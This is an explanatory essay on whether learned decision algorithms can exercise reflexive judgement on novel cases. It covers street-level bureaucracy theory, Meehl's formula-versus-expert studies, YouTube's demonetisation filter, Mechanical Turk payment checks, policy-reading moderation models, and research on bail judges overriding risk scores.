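# The limits of algorithms for reflexive judgement and adaptation to novel situations in high-stakes decisions

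## The argument that algorithms cannot rethink a decision before making it

Courts, welfare agencies, employers and online platforms use algorithms to make decisions about individuals, or to advise the officials who make them. Many of these algorithms are learned models, whose designers fit the decision rule to past examples instead of writing it by hand. An influential objection to these models is that they can only apply the rule they already have, whereas a judge or caseworker who meets a case the rules did not foresee can stop and ask what the rules are for.

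*Street–Level Algorithms* (Alkhatib and Bernstein, 2019) illustrates the objection with photographs of breastfeeding. In 2008 mothers protested when Facebook acted against such pictures under its ban on nudity. The company changed the policy to allow nudity in breastfeeding, but the new policy did not settle whether a picture counted as breastfeeding if the baby wasn't eating, or if an older child, an adult or an animal was at the breast. The moderation team debated these cases as they came up, along with the reasons for allowing or forbidding them, and then decided which to allow. By 2019 Facebook was using a trained classifier (a learned model that sorts items into categories) to detect nudity. The classifier's boundary was set before any given photograph arrived, and several of these kinds of picture were removed as a result.

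Alkhatib and Bernstein use this example as an illustration and do not count how many pictures the team or the classifier got wrong. They also compare a team that makes policy with a program that carries it out, though the team's closer counterpart may be the engineers who retrain the classifier. But the example does make clear what they think the classifier lacks, which is the ability to rethink a decision before making it.

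### Officials who make policy case by case

The theory behind the example comes from political science. Lipsky (1969), in *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy*, gave the name "street-level bureaucrats" to public employees who constantly deal with citizens, have fairly wide independence, and can significantly affect those citizens' lives. He was thinking mainly of police officers, teachers and lower-court judges. These officials turn general policy into decisions about individuals, and Lipsky (1980), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, argued that their decisions and routines effectively become the policy. For example, a police force that never tickets drivers who are slightly over the speed limit has, in practice, raised the limit.

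Officials can do this because they have discretion, the authority to depart from a rule or recommendation in an individual case. According to Alkhatib and Bernstein, using discretion well depends on reflexivity, which means reconsidering a criterion and its purpose in light of a case before deciding the case. Suppose a student who learned the material in a job asks to join a course without having taken the required earlier course. The teacher can consider what the requirement is meant to ensure, conclude that the student already has it, and waive the requirement. This slightly changes the rule for later students with similar histories.

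Alkhatib and Bernstein call a system that makes such decisions about people directly a street-level algorithm. They argue that the official refines the criterion before deciding, whereas the algorithm's criterion can change only after it has decided. Training adjusts the model on past cases with known answers until a boundary separates them reasonably well, with "remove" on one side, say, and "keep" on the other. The model decides a new case by which side it falls on. If the person affected complains, or a reviewer marks the decision as wrong, engineers can add the case to the training data and move the boundary, but by then the model has decided this case and perhaps many like it. Some systems never receive any correction. Even in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, the reward comes only after the program has acted.

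The delay would matter less if the model could identify the cases it was likely to get wrong, because a designer could then have the system defer those cases to a person. Alkhatib and Bernstein recommend this for low-confidence cases but point out that models are often highly confident when they get unusual cases wrong, as with a comment containing a slur that a moderation model was not trained on. A common kind of classifier computes a score *z* for each case, which measures how far the case lies from the boundary between two categories, and converts it into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A score of 0 gives 50%, a score of 2 gives 88%, and a score of 5 gives over 99%. The calculation does not measure whether the case resembles anything in the training data, so an unusual case can lie far on the wrong side of the boundary and still get a probability of 99%.

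The idea behind this argument is much older than computers. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle observed that laws have to be general and that some cases will not fit them. He described equity as a correction of the law for such cases, in which the judge decides as the lawgiver would have if he had known of the case. This is close to reflexivity in the sense used here, because the judge looks past the law's wording to its purpose.

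In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith made a related distinction between reckoning, the calculation at which computers excel, and judgement, which requires a commitment to the world that the calculation is about and a sense of responsibility for getting it right. His claim is more demanding than Alkhatib and Bernstein's. An engineer could in principle meet their objection, which is about timing, with a system that revised its boundary before each decision, but on Smith's account such a system might still only be reckoning.

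### Three claims, and several kinds of unusual case

The argument contains three claims that need not all be true together: that learned models fail on unusual cases, that they cannot examine their own criteria before deciding, and that a person who may overrule them does better. A model might fail on a rare case because it lacks a relevant fact, and reflection would not help then. A model that cannot reflect might still do well on unusual cases if they resemble ordinary ones in the respects that matter. Even if a model fails and cannot reflect, the person supervising it might do worse, by misreading the same case or by wrongly overruling the model in many others. A well-documented error by an algorithm therefore shows that it failed on an unusual case, but does not by itself show why it failed or who would have done better.

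"Unusual" is also imprecise. A novel case is of a kind that was absent from the examples a model learned from, as the picture of an animal at the breast may have been. A marginal case is of a kind that was rare in those examples, or is close to the line between two decisions. Distribution shift is a change between the cases a model learned from and the cases it now decides. It happens, for example, when a word changes its meaning or when people begin to discuss in public what they used to keep private.

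Alkhatib and Bernstein mostly treat novel and borderline cases together, and apply the same analysis to YouTube's advertising filter, automated payment checks for online workers and bail recommendations. But the remedies differ. More examples help with cases that are merely rare. They help less with a photograph that is borderline because people disagree about where the line should go. After circumstances change, old examples can mislead, and the model needs recent ones, which exist only once the change is under way. Borderline cases at least tend to get low confidence, so a system can find them and pass them on, but it may miss a novel case because it gives that case high confidence.

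### Whether more data would help

Alkhatib and Bernstein think that adding training data is almost a waste of resources for important cases at the margin. Their reasoning concerns combinations of traits. If five traits are independent of one another and each occurs in one person in ten, then (1/10)^5 of people, or one in 100,000, have all five. A set of 50,000 records would hold 0.5 such people on average, with about a 61% chance of holding none.

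They add that a dataset ten or even a hundred times larger may bring in only one more example. This is too pessimistic for five traits of this kind, because 500,000 records would hold five such people on average. With six traits, 500,000 records would hold an average of 0.5, and with seven it would take five million records to reach 0.5. So whether the claim is true depends on how rare the combination is. Real traits also tend to cluster, which can make a combination far more or far less common than multiplying their frequencies suggests.

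One reply is that a model may generalise without an exact match. In the same 50,000 records, each trait appears about 5,000 times, each pair 500 times, each set of three 50 times and each set of four 5 times. A model can learn from these what each trait contributes and how some traits modify one another, then combine what it has learned to make a prediction for a person with no precedent in the data. Models have to do something like this nearly all the time. Twenty independent yes-or-no traits, each of which half the population has, yield over a million combinations, so about 95% of new people would match nobody in the 50,000 records, and a model that needed an exact match would fail on them.

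The argument depends on whether the full combination behaves as its parts would lead one to expect. Alkhatib and Bernstein appeal to intersectionality, the idea that a combination such as being a woman and a person of colour is a distinct situation rather than the sum of two others. Where that is true, a model that adds up the parts will misjudge the people whose records are scarcest. The rarity calculation shows that the data will probably not reveal such cases, but it cannot show how often they occur.

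### The case for the formula

Older research gives reasons to doubt that a person would do better. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of a statistical formula. After one study was later corrected, the formula matched or beat the experts in all of them.

Four decades later, Grove and Meehl (1996) reported on 136 such studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. The earliest comparison they knew of, published in 1928, concerned parole in Illinois. A sociologist named Burgess counted how many of 21 factors, such as age and number of previous offences, were favourable for each of 3,000 offenders. This tally was a primitive risk score, a number that estimates how likely a person is to do something, such as miss a court date or reoffend.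 Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the tally at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left a sizeable share of cases undecided.

The 136 studies tested formulas ranging from a single cut-off on one variable to multiple regression and some early artificial intelligence techniques. Grove and Meehl counted a study as favouring one side only if the difference in accuracy was large enough to matter in practice, roughly the difference between 50% and 60% correct. By that standard, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were about even and 8 favoured the expert. In most of the studies the experts had all of the formula's information and more, and the formula never had more than the expert. The eight studies that favoured the expert had nothing obvious in common, and the experts' training and experience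 made little or no difference. In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, the philosophers Bishop and Trout drew from this pattern a general rule for social prediction, that formulas given the same evidence as human experts are at least as reliable and typically more so.

In these results, formulas that allowed one factor to alter the effect of another did better on average than formulas that simply added factors up, but almost all of the difference came from one 1965 study of a personality test. Without that study, the advantage was about two percentage points in the share of correct predictions. Simple addition therefore seems to lose little accuracy in typical cases, but this average is weak evidence about the rare person whose outcome depends on how the factors combine.

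Grove and Meehl also answered the complaint that statistics are irrelevant to a unique individual. A patient who is considering a dangerous operation asks how often it works and how many people die of it. Nobody would be satisfied if the surgeon replied that the patient is unique and should not care about percentages. Their argument is a good one, but they conceded that choosing the reference class, the group whose record supplies the probability, remains a real problem. The same patient belongs to many groups with different success rates, and it is not obvious which rate to use. The problem is acute for a person with five rare traits, because the group that fits best has almost nobody in it.

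They were fairly unconcerned about distribution shift. They argued that if a formula beats clinicians by 20% in several places, it would still be ahead after losing 10% in a new clinic, and a clerk could check this by tallying hits and misses. They assumed that the new clinic has no positive reason to think its patients are extremely unlike the others. That is reasonable for a psychiatric clinic in the next state, but much less so for a platform where users keep inventing new things to post.

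This evidence counts heavily against assuming that people predict better than formulas. It is much weaker evidence against Alkhatib and Bernstein's argument about reflexivity, because all 136 studies had an outcome to check the predictions against, such as whether a patient recovered or a firm went bankrupt. No later event can show whether a photograph of an adult at the breast falls under the breastfeeding exception, because that depends on what the exception is for, which somebody has to decide. Bail decisions involve both kinds of question, since whether a defendant returns to court is a matter of fact but how much risk justifies jail is not.

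### When an override helps

Meehl himself described a situation in which a sensible person would abandon the formula. An equation gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then we learn that he has just broken his leg. "Broken-leg case" has since become the standard term for a rare, decisive fact that a person can see and the formula does not contain. Unlike the breastfeeding example, this case involves learning one more fact and does not require anyone to reconsider a criterion.

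The strongest reason to let a person override an algorithm's recommendation is that the person may know of a "broken leg", a rare fact that the algorithm doesn't take into account and that changes what the right decision is. Many institutions go further and set up human oversight, in which a person can review, correct or stop an algorithm's decisions. But people also mistake other facts for broken legs.

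In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, each case has two possible decisions and all mistakes are equally serious. The model gets 20 true exceptions wrong, and a reviewer corrects 15 of them. The reviewer also overrides the model in 50 ordinary cases that merely looked odd, but the model had been right in 35 of those.

| Cases the reviewer overrides | Number | Errors corrected | Right decisions spoiled |
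|---|---|---|---|
| True exceptions | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Ordinary cases | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| Total | 65 | 30 | 35 |

The reviewer has corrected 30 decisions and made 35 worse, for a net loss of 5. Anyone who looked only at the exceptions would have concluded that the oversight worked very well.

If all errors are equally harmful, overrides help when the model was wrong in more than half of the cases the reviewer overrides. Here it was wrong in only 30 of 65, or 46%. The model's accuracy over all 1,000 cases doesn't settle whether overrides help, because its accuracy on the cases a reviewer overrides can be much higher or lower.

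Mistakes rarely cost the same in practice. Let *b* be the benefit of correcting one error, *c* the cost of spoiling one right decision, and *p* the share of overridden cases in which the model was wrong. Overrides help on balance when *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, which is the same as

*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*).

If correcting a wrong decision counts twice as much as spoiling a right one, the threshold falls to one third, and the reviewer in the example produces a net gain of 60 − 35 = 25 units. If spoiling a right decision counts twice as much as correcting a wrong one, the threshold rises to two thirds, and the net result is 30 − 70 = −40 units. Two people can therefore agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether the reviewer should be able to override, because they differ in how they weigh a needless detention against a crime that detention would have prevented.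 The condition also assumes that changing a wrong answer produces the right one. Where there are many options, the reviewer has a harder test to pass, because a change can replace one wrong answer with another, as when a prison sentence that was too long becomes too short.

A reviewer can also override too rarely because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough scrutiny. A reviewer who never overrides the algorithm spoils no correct decisions but leaves all 20 exceptions uncorrected. Determining whether judges clear the threshold when they overrule a risk score in bail cases requires empirical evidence.

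### What the theory takes for granted

Officials who are free to rethink a criterion can also abuse that freedom. Alkhatib and Bernstein describe street-level bureaucrats as agents of immense prejudice in the past. They mention insurance guidelines that rated racially integrated neighbourhoods as inherently less safe than white ones, and police in Boston who took payoffs to use their discretion in favour of criminal enterprises.

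Prejudice aside, officials often do not reflect in the way the theory requires. Lipsky wrote in 1969 that judges in big-city lower courts each faced tens of thousands of cases a year, and that they set bail and passed sentence without knowing the defendant's background. A police officer who breaks up a bar fight may arrest both people because there is no time to find out who started it. In his later book, Lipsky argued that officials ought to respond to the individual, but their workload makes them process people in bulk, at best by fair routines and at worst by favouritism and stereotype.

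The political theorist Zacka reached a similar view in *When the State Meets the Street*, after eight months of fieldwork in an anti-poverty agency in the northeastern United States. Vague and conflicting directives left the staff plenty of discretion. They were also expected to be efficient, fair, responsive and respectful all at once, which they could not manage with a full waiting room. Zacka argues that many such workers respond by narrowing their idea of the job to one of these demands and neglecting the rest, which looks rather like applying a fixed criterion. Alkhatib and Bernstein are therefore, to some extent, comparing an algorithm as it runs in practice with an official at their best.

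Alkhatib and Bernstein assume that algorithms need feedback or further training before their criteria change, and that they will keep labelling marginal and novel cases with unwarranted confidence. In 2019 they saw nothing in emerging designs that challenged either assumption, but they allowed that the situation might improve if something did. Language models can now write out their reasoning about a case before they answer, so whether either assumption still holds is an open question that needs testing.

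Alkhatib and Bernstein also say that the theory of street-level bureaucracy offers little about what happens when officials and algorithms work together. Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues (2020) tried to fill this gap in *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems*, using the work of the sociologist Michel Crozier. Crozier had studied a French state-owned industrial monopoly whose rules covered nearly everything except machine breakdowns. Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines, so they decided how and when repairs took place and gained a power that no rule had given them. Pääkkönen and colleagues argue that automation similarly moves discretion to wherever uncertainty about the algorithm persists, rather than abolishing it.

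Their clearest case is a system for allocating housing to homeless people in Los Angeles, which the political scientist Virginia Eubanks documented. Staff gave each applicant a standard survey, one algorithm used the answers to rank applicants by need, and another matched them with available homes. The rules gave nobody any discretion, but workers at different agencies recorded the same applicants' answers differently, partly because of the applicant's attitude and partly because of the workers' own ideas about how the system should work.

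Pääkkönen and colleagues reinterpret other people's fieldwork and do not measure whether such discretion improves or worsens decisions. In Los Angeles, it clearly let in considerations unrelated to need. But the case makes it harder to describe these systems as an inflexible algorithm whose output a reflective person checks. The people who enter the data may have the most influence over a decision, and a reviewer at the end of the process sees only the resulting score.

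## YouTube's advertising filter and automated payment checks for online workers

The first case that Alkhatib and Bernstein examine in detail is YouTube's system for deciding which videos can earn their makers money from advertisements. Videos must meet YouTube's guidelines for advertisers, which in 2019 ruled out controversial issues, dangerous substances, harmful acts, inappropriate language and sexually suggestive content. Learned models apply the guidelines. They check the title, thumbnail, description, tags and the video itself, according to Google's *Monetization systems or 'the ads algorithm' explained*. A video that fails is "demonetised", meaning it carries few or no advertisements.

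In June 2018 Chase Ross, who often made videos about his experience as a transgender man, published screenshots of videos that had lost their advertising. Tubefilter (2018) reported that one of them, marking the fifth anniversary of his surgery, lost its advertising "right away" when he put "transgender" in the title. According to Alkhatib and Bernstein, the same videos earned money normally once their makers removed the word. Other creators ran similar tests in 2019. The Daily Dot described a video that lost advertising when its title included "lesbian" and "LGBTQ" but kept it when the title used "straight" and "heterosexual".

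Meanwhile, YouTube's models passed videos they should have caught. Imitations of children's cartoons showed Peppa Pig being tortured at the dentist's and other characters killing each other, and some reached YouTube Kids, the site's section for children.

### How yesterday's videos produce both errors

Engineers train such a filter in batches, so it classifies new videos using older data. Suppose a batch contains 1,000 videos with "transgender" in the title, and reviewers labelled 900 of them as sexual. A model that relied on this word alone would give the next such video a 90% chance of being sexual. Now suppose people upload 9,000 videos about their own lives with the same word in the title, along with 1,000 more like those in the batch. Only 900 of these 10,000 videos (9%) are sexual, but the model will still give each one a 90% chance until engineers retrain it.

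With the cartoons, the old data cause the opposite error, making a violent video look harmless. If 99,990 of 100,000 earlier videos with a famous cartoon pig were harmless, the pig is strong evidence that a video is harmless. Anyone who wants to get a violent video past the filter therefore has a good reason to use the pig. A real classifier combines many more cues, but one heavily weighted cue can still change how it classifies a video.

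YouTube denied keeping a list of forbidden words. In a statement that Tubefilter (2019) published, the company said it used machine learning, that its systems sometimes made mistakes, and that successful appeals improved them. It also said it tested every new advertising classifier on videos by LGBTQ creators. The denial is compatible with the creators' results, because a learned model can give weight to a word that nobody put on a list.

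YouTube had already apologised in June 2018. SlashGear's *YouTube Apologizes Over Anti-LGBT Ads And Monetization Issues* reported that the company acknowledged concerns about how it enforced its advertising policy. Alkhatib and Bernstein quote a different apology, in which YouTube said that its systems made mistakes about "context and nuances". However, Michigan Public (2019) traced those words to a 2017 post about which videos YouTube restricted, so they predate Ross's complaint. In that earlier dispute, YouTube changed its policy to explicitly allow LGBTQ videos in Restricted Mode, a setting that filters what viewers can see. After the cartoon scandal, it revised its policies and algorithms.

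### Other explanations for YouTube's errors

Delay does not easily explain why the filter's errors persisted, because creators complained in 2017, 2018 and 2019, which left YouTube plenty of time to retrain its models. Alkhatib and Bernstein suggest that transgender people had not previously spoken so publicly about their lives, but they also describe YouTube as a place where transgender people had once been unusually candid, so the filter's designers probably had harmless examples available. Biased labels or a crude reliance on certain words would explain the persistent errors better, since retraining on biased labels reproduces them.

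The evidence about the word itself is also limited. Ross told the Daily Dot that over 150 of his videos had lost advertising in the previous year. Most had "trans" or "transgender" in the title, dealt with a sex-related topic or showed a prosthetic, so the word may not have been the only cue. His retitling test is better evidence because the video stayed the same, but such tests covered only a few videos and give no overall error rate. In *A Message on Pride and LGBTQ Initiatives*, YouTube blamed some creators' fluctuating income on advertisers who had paused their spending. Paused spending could explain a fall in income across a channel, but not why a video lost its advertising when its title changed.

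The guidelines may also have been at fault. They excluded "controversial issues", and a human reviewer who applied that phrase literally in 2018 might also have removed the advertising. Reflexivity would help if the reviewer were free to question the phrase's purpose, but reviewers usually aren't. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues write in *CoPE* (2025), a paper on their moderation model of the same name, that frontline reviewers are largely not allowed to use discretion and suffer from cognitive and emotional overload. Specialist teams consider the platform's wider priorities but can examine only a tiny fraction of cases. Chakrabarti and Willner work for the company behind the model, which gives them a reason to stress the faults of existing systems, but their description fits what Lipsky found in public offices.

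The cartoons are a weaker example of missing reflexivity, because judging a torture scene unsuitable for small children doesn't require reconsidering any criterion. The filter failed to recognise what the video showed, and the uploaders had disguised it.

### Payment by agreement

Alkhatib and Bernstein's second case comes from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people are paid to do small tasks such as transcribing audio. Requesters, the customers who post the tasks, can reject work without paying for it. They rarely read the answers themselves and instead use software to compare each worker's answers with other workers' answers or with a stored answer the requester believes is correct.

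Suppose five workers identify the birds in 20 photographs. Eighteen show house sparrows and two show dunnocks, which look similar. Four workers answer "sparrow" every time, while the fifth knows birds and gets all 20 right. The majority answer is "sparrow" for every photograph, so the four careless workers agree with it 100% of the time and the expert 90%. If the requester rejects anyone below 95%, only the expert goes unpaid. The same would happen if the requester checked the work against stored answers and whoever prepared them had also mistaken the dunnocks for sparrows.

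Requesters use majority voting because it works well on easy questions. If five people independently answer a question with two options, and each has an 80% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 94% of the time. But on a hard question where each has a 30% chance, the majority will be right about 16% of the time. A worker who answers the hard question correctly has about a 65% chance of being outvoted.

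More data won't easily fix this, because requesters often post tasks for which no good answers exist yet. A rejection also harms the worker's reputation on the site, which makes it harder to get more work. Alkhatib and Bernstein compare the software with a factory foreman, who could judge an unusual piece of work by the circumstances in which someone did it.

The comparison is most convincing when instructions are ambiguous. If a requester asks workers to count the people in a picture, some will include a face on a poster and others won't. A foreman could ask what the count was for and accept both readings. In the dunnock example, though, the requester only needs a better way to identify the bird in the photograph.

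The payment rule matters at least as much as the algorithm. If a requester discarded an unpopular answer but still paid for it, a mistaken vote would spoil some data without making the worker lose pay. Alkhatib and Bernstein cite research on workers' fears of mass rejection, but they don't give a figure for how often correct answers go unpaid.

### Moderation models that read the policy

Developers have since found a way to change a moderation filter's criteria without retraining it. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of language models that receive a written policy along with each piece of text, explain how the policy applies, and then label the text. If a platform decides that discussing gender identity is not sexual content, it can add a sentence saying so and use the revised policy for the next post.

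OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an internal test in which models applied several policies at once. An item counted as right only if the model gave the correct label under every policy. The larger model got 46.3% of items right and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 Thinking, a general-purpose model. These figures understate accuracy on individual policies. For example, with ten policies and independent errors, a model that was 93% accurate on each policy would get only 48% of items right.

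On two public datasets, the models' F1 scores were between 79% and 83%. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged items that break the rules, with recall, the share of rule-breaking items that the model flags. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples could do better than gpt-oss-safeguard.

Later tests by other groups gave mixed results. Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, tested the smaller model on policies for 20 categories that they had kept out of their own model's training. Its F1 fell from 86.7% at the lowest reasoning effort to 77.7% at the highest, while the average time per item, measured across all their tests, rose from 8 to 63 seconds. Their own newer model, also called AdaGuard, scored 88.2% with reasoning and 86.6% without. They work at the bank Capital One and were testing a competitor to their own system. Other models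 had generated the test policies and answers, and people had checked them.

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) used real posts from the social network Bluesky, 4,000 of them labelled by hand. In a random sample of 1,000, the best general-purpose model, Gemini 3.5, found 67% of the harmful posts when it had the full policy, and 55% of the posts it flagged were harmful. Everything Bluesky's own system flagged was harmful, but it found only 12% of the harmful posts. The F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 0.60 for Gemini and 0.22 for Bluesky's system. Only about 27 posts in the sample were harmful, so these results could change considerably with another sample.

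Shieldstral, a 2026 model trained to follow different policies, did badly on the same sample, flagging 34% of the posts compared with 10% for the general-purpose model it was based on. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) reports a different failure caused by unfamiliar content. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model missed most of the harmful instructions to robots when it applied policies borrowed from other safety tools.

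### How much of the delay remains

Maginative's trade report *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* claimed that platforms could now change their rules in hours instead of weeks. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) reply in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that people still have to write, evaluate and try out the new policy.

Suppose a filter makes 1,000 wrong decisions a day about a new kind of post. The platform takes ten days to notice and five to agree on a rule, and its engineers then take 21 days to collect examples and retrain the filter. By then, it has made 36,000 errors. If writing and testing a new policy took one day instead of 21, the total would fall to 16,000, but the first 15,000 errors would still happen. The YouTube complaints lasted so long that slow retraining was probably not the main obstacle there.

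Adding a sentence to the policy may also have less effect than its writer expects. *SingGuard* (2026), which describes another moderation model, warns that giving a model a new policy does not guarantee that its judgement will change. The model was therefore trained on examples whose correct label changed when an exemption was added or a rule was widened. Majumdar and colleagues left open how models respond in practice when a platform revises its policy.

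Alternatively, a system can learn from complaints without being retrained. *LiSA* (2026) describes a filter that stores lessons from users' reports in a memory, which its operators refresh periodically. This shortens the delay further, but users still report decisions only after the filter has made them.

A model that writes out its reasons before deciding is not necessarily reflexive either, because it can reason carefully about how to apply a rule without checking whether the rule suits the case. Majumdar and colleagues gave their models the purposes behind Bluesky's policy in some runs and its detailed rules in others. The purposes helped mainly in one family of models, while the detailed rules raised F1 in all of them. This suggests that the models gained more from further rules than from the rules' purposes, but the evidence is weak because the researchers did not choose posts on which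 a rule and its purpose conflicted.

Cost also limits the change. OpenAI says it uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content its internal policy-reading model assesses. If a classifier confidently clears a novel case, the slower model may never assess it.

### Appeals that show similar cases

Alkhatib and Bernstein proposed better appeals for decisions that a filter gets wrong. A classifier can represent each video as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and videos it treats as alike have similar embeddings. When YouTube demonetises a video about gender identity, it could show the creator a few videos with the closest embeddings. If these were sexual videos, the creator could explain to a reviewer how their own video differs. Alkhatib and Bernstein also wanted the reviewer to be independent of the original decision, and suggested compensation for lost income.

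They offered this as an idea and conceded that it might not work. One difficulty is that similar videos don't show which feature caused the decision. Ross learned more by changing one word in a title than he would have from seeing similar videos. Those videos would also help people who make disguised cartoons see how close they were to the boundary. On Mechanical Turk, the similar cases would often be answers from the workers who had just outvoted the person.

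Majumdar and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They gave models past decisions as a guide, and the models did much worse with the most similar posts than with typical examples of each category, because the similar posts led them to flag too much. A human reviewer might handle close comparisons better, but the result is a reason to test the proposal before relying on it.

In a 2019 statement, YouTube encouraged creators to appeal but did not say how often appeals succeeded. Even a success rate would be hard to interpret. If 500 of 10,000 affected creators appeal and 200 win, 40% of appeals succeed, but the filter's error rate could be anywhere from 2% to 97%, depending on how many of the 9,500 who did not appeal were also misjudged.

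Checking a sample of decisions gives a better estimate of how many appeals should succeed. In a sample balanced across nine categories, Majumdar and colleagues judged that about 16% of the posts Bluesky had labelled as harmful were safe. They also judged 35% of 1,000 similar but unlabelled posts to be harmful. Appeals by the people who posted them would not reveal these misses, just as the makers of violent Peppa Pig videos would not have complained that YouTube let the videos through.

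## Bail: judges who override a risk score

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The judge can release the defendant on a promise to return, add conditions such as drug treatment or regular check-ins, or set money bail, a sum that the defendant pays to get out and can lose by breaking the terms of release. Defendants who can't raise the money stay in jail. In many places the judge also receives a risk score and a recommendation, which the judge can override. When a defendant is released, researchers can check whether the defendant returned to court and whether there was a new arrest. This makes bail a better test of overrides than content moderation, where people often disagree about the right answer.

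### What the score uses and what it leaves out

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first in the United States to adopt a pretrial risk score. The data cover 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The law told these judges to release most defendants while keeping misconduct low, where misconduct meant missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime. The judges could consider only facts relevant to the risk of misconduct.

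The city's tool was a simple points system, built from factors that were statistically associated with misconduct among local defendants. It gave points for the defendant's age, age at first arrest, previous convictions, pending charges and type of charge, and for being on probation, parole or pretrial release at the time. One total estimated the risk of missing court and another the risk of a new arrest, and the judge saw each as a number from 1 to 6. The tool recommended detaining defendants who scored 6 for new arrests, about 16% of the total. It recommended releasing the rest, many of them with check-ins by phone or in person.

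The judge's report also contained information that the score did not use, such as a detailed description of the charges and the defendant's address, telephone number, race and gender. A pretrial officer could add aggravating factors and, with a supervisor's approval, advise the judge to depart from the recommendation. Officers did this in about 8% of cases, nearly always to urge detention.

One report in the study concerns a homeless defendant charged with endangering the welfare of children. The defendant scored 5 for risk of missing court and 4 for risk of a new arrest, so the recommendation was release with in-person check-ins. The officer advised a harsher decision, citing a threat to a victim, a witness or the community, signs of a mental illness that might lead to harm, and the defendant's being already on release for similar charges.

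Judges generally made up their minds from this report before the hearing, which took place by video and usually lasted less than five minutes. They typically asked the defendant no questions, and the prosecutor almost never attended. These judges worked much more like those in the hurried courts that Lipsky described in 1969 than like the reflective official in Alkhatib and Bernstein's theory.

The judges still overrode the score's recommendation in 18% of cases. They released 54% of the defendants recommended for detention and detained 12% of those recommended for release.

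### Outcomes that nobody observes

When a judge releases a defendant against the recommendation, the court eventually learns whether that person misbehaved, but nobody finds out what a defendant jailed against the recommendation would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Jailed defendants might not have behaved like released defendants with the same score, because the judge may have jailed them for something the score leaves out. A study of overrides needs to detect whether judges do this, so it can't assume the two groups are alike. But with no assumption about how jailed defendants would have behaved, the range of possible results is too wide to be useful. Angelova and colleagues calculated the results if every jailed defendant would have behaved well and if every one would have misbehaved. Between these two extremes, the share of judges who did worse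 than the score could be anything from 0% to 98%.

They narrowed this range by using the court's rota. Defendants arrested at the same time and place were assigned to judges more or less by chance, so each judge saw a similar mix of people. Some judges were much more lenient than others, and the lenient judges' cases show what happens when almost everyone below a given risk score is released.

Suppose that, among defendants with low scores, misconduct is 12% for judges who release 80% of them and 13% for judges who release 90%. Extending that trend suggests that misconduct would be 14% if judges released all of them. Angelova and colleagues made this kind of estimate at many cut-offs. They used the estimates to draw a curve showing the misconduct rate that would have resulted from using the score alone at any given release rate.

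They then compared each judge's decisions with releases based on the score at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants and 16% of those misbehaved, while releasing the 80% ranked least risky by the score would have led to only 14% misbehaving, the judge did two percentage points worse. A judge who followed the score's ranking but preferred to release more defendants would show no difference. The comparison measures how well judges identify risky defendants, not how much risk they are willing to accept.

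### Nine judges in ten did worse than the score

By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the score when they overrode it. On average, their overrides raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Angelova and colleagues estimated that 69% of the judges did worse than a lottery that released the same share of defendants at random.

The comparison with the lottery is much less certain than the 90% figure. Its standard error is 14 percentage points, compared with 6, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 97%.

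About 15.9% of the defendants whom judges released went on to misbehave, but the researchers estimated that the rate would have been only 14.7% if judges had released everybody. If these estimates are right, the people in jail were less risky on average than the people the judges released, though the gap between the two rates is small enough to be partly noise. Releasing everybody would still have led to more misconduct in total. Out of 1,000 defendants, the judges released about 830, of whom 132 misbehaved. Releasing all 1,000 would have led to about 147 cases of misconduct, 15 more, but would have kept 170 people out of jail.

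The 90% figure barely changed when Angelova and colleagues weighted each offence by its cost to society, and the results were similar when they counted only missed court dates or only new arrests. When they grouped defendants by race, age, education level or charge, at least 74% of judges did worse than the score in every group. They also tried a more sophisticated machine-learning model, which combined many decision trees, on the same inputs. It lowered misconduct by only another 0.4 points, so the original score's simplicity seems to have made little difference. These figures come from the 2023 working paper, and the same 90% appears in the abstract of the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

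### What the better judges seem to know

The other 10% of judges did better than the score, and this was probably not just luck. A judge's results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half fairly well, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for statistical noise. Experience, gender, political affiliation and legal training did not predict who would do well. Only a past career in law enforcement did, and judges with that background were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group.

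The "high-skill" group may include some judges who are only average, so it is not quite the same as the 10%. The estimates for individual judges were too noisy to identify exactly who beat the score, so the researchers separated out the judges who very probably did worse and counted everyone else as high-skill.

The two groups overrode the score equally often, at similar risk levels and for defendants with similar records. To find out where the groups differed, Angelova and colleagues trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only the information that went into the score. Such a model applies the judges' usual habits consistently and ignores everything else in the report. The two models performed almost identically, but the stronger judges did better than their model and the weaker judges did worse than theirs. When something outside the score led judges to depart from habit,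 this tended to help in the stronger group and do harm in the weaker one.

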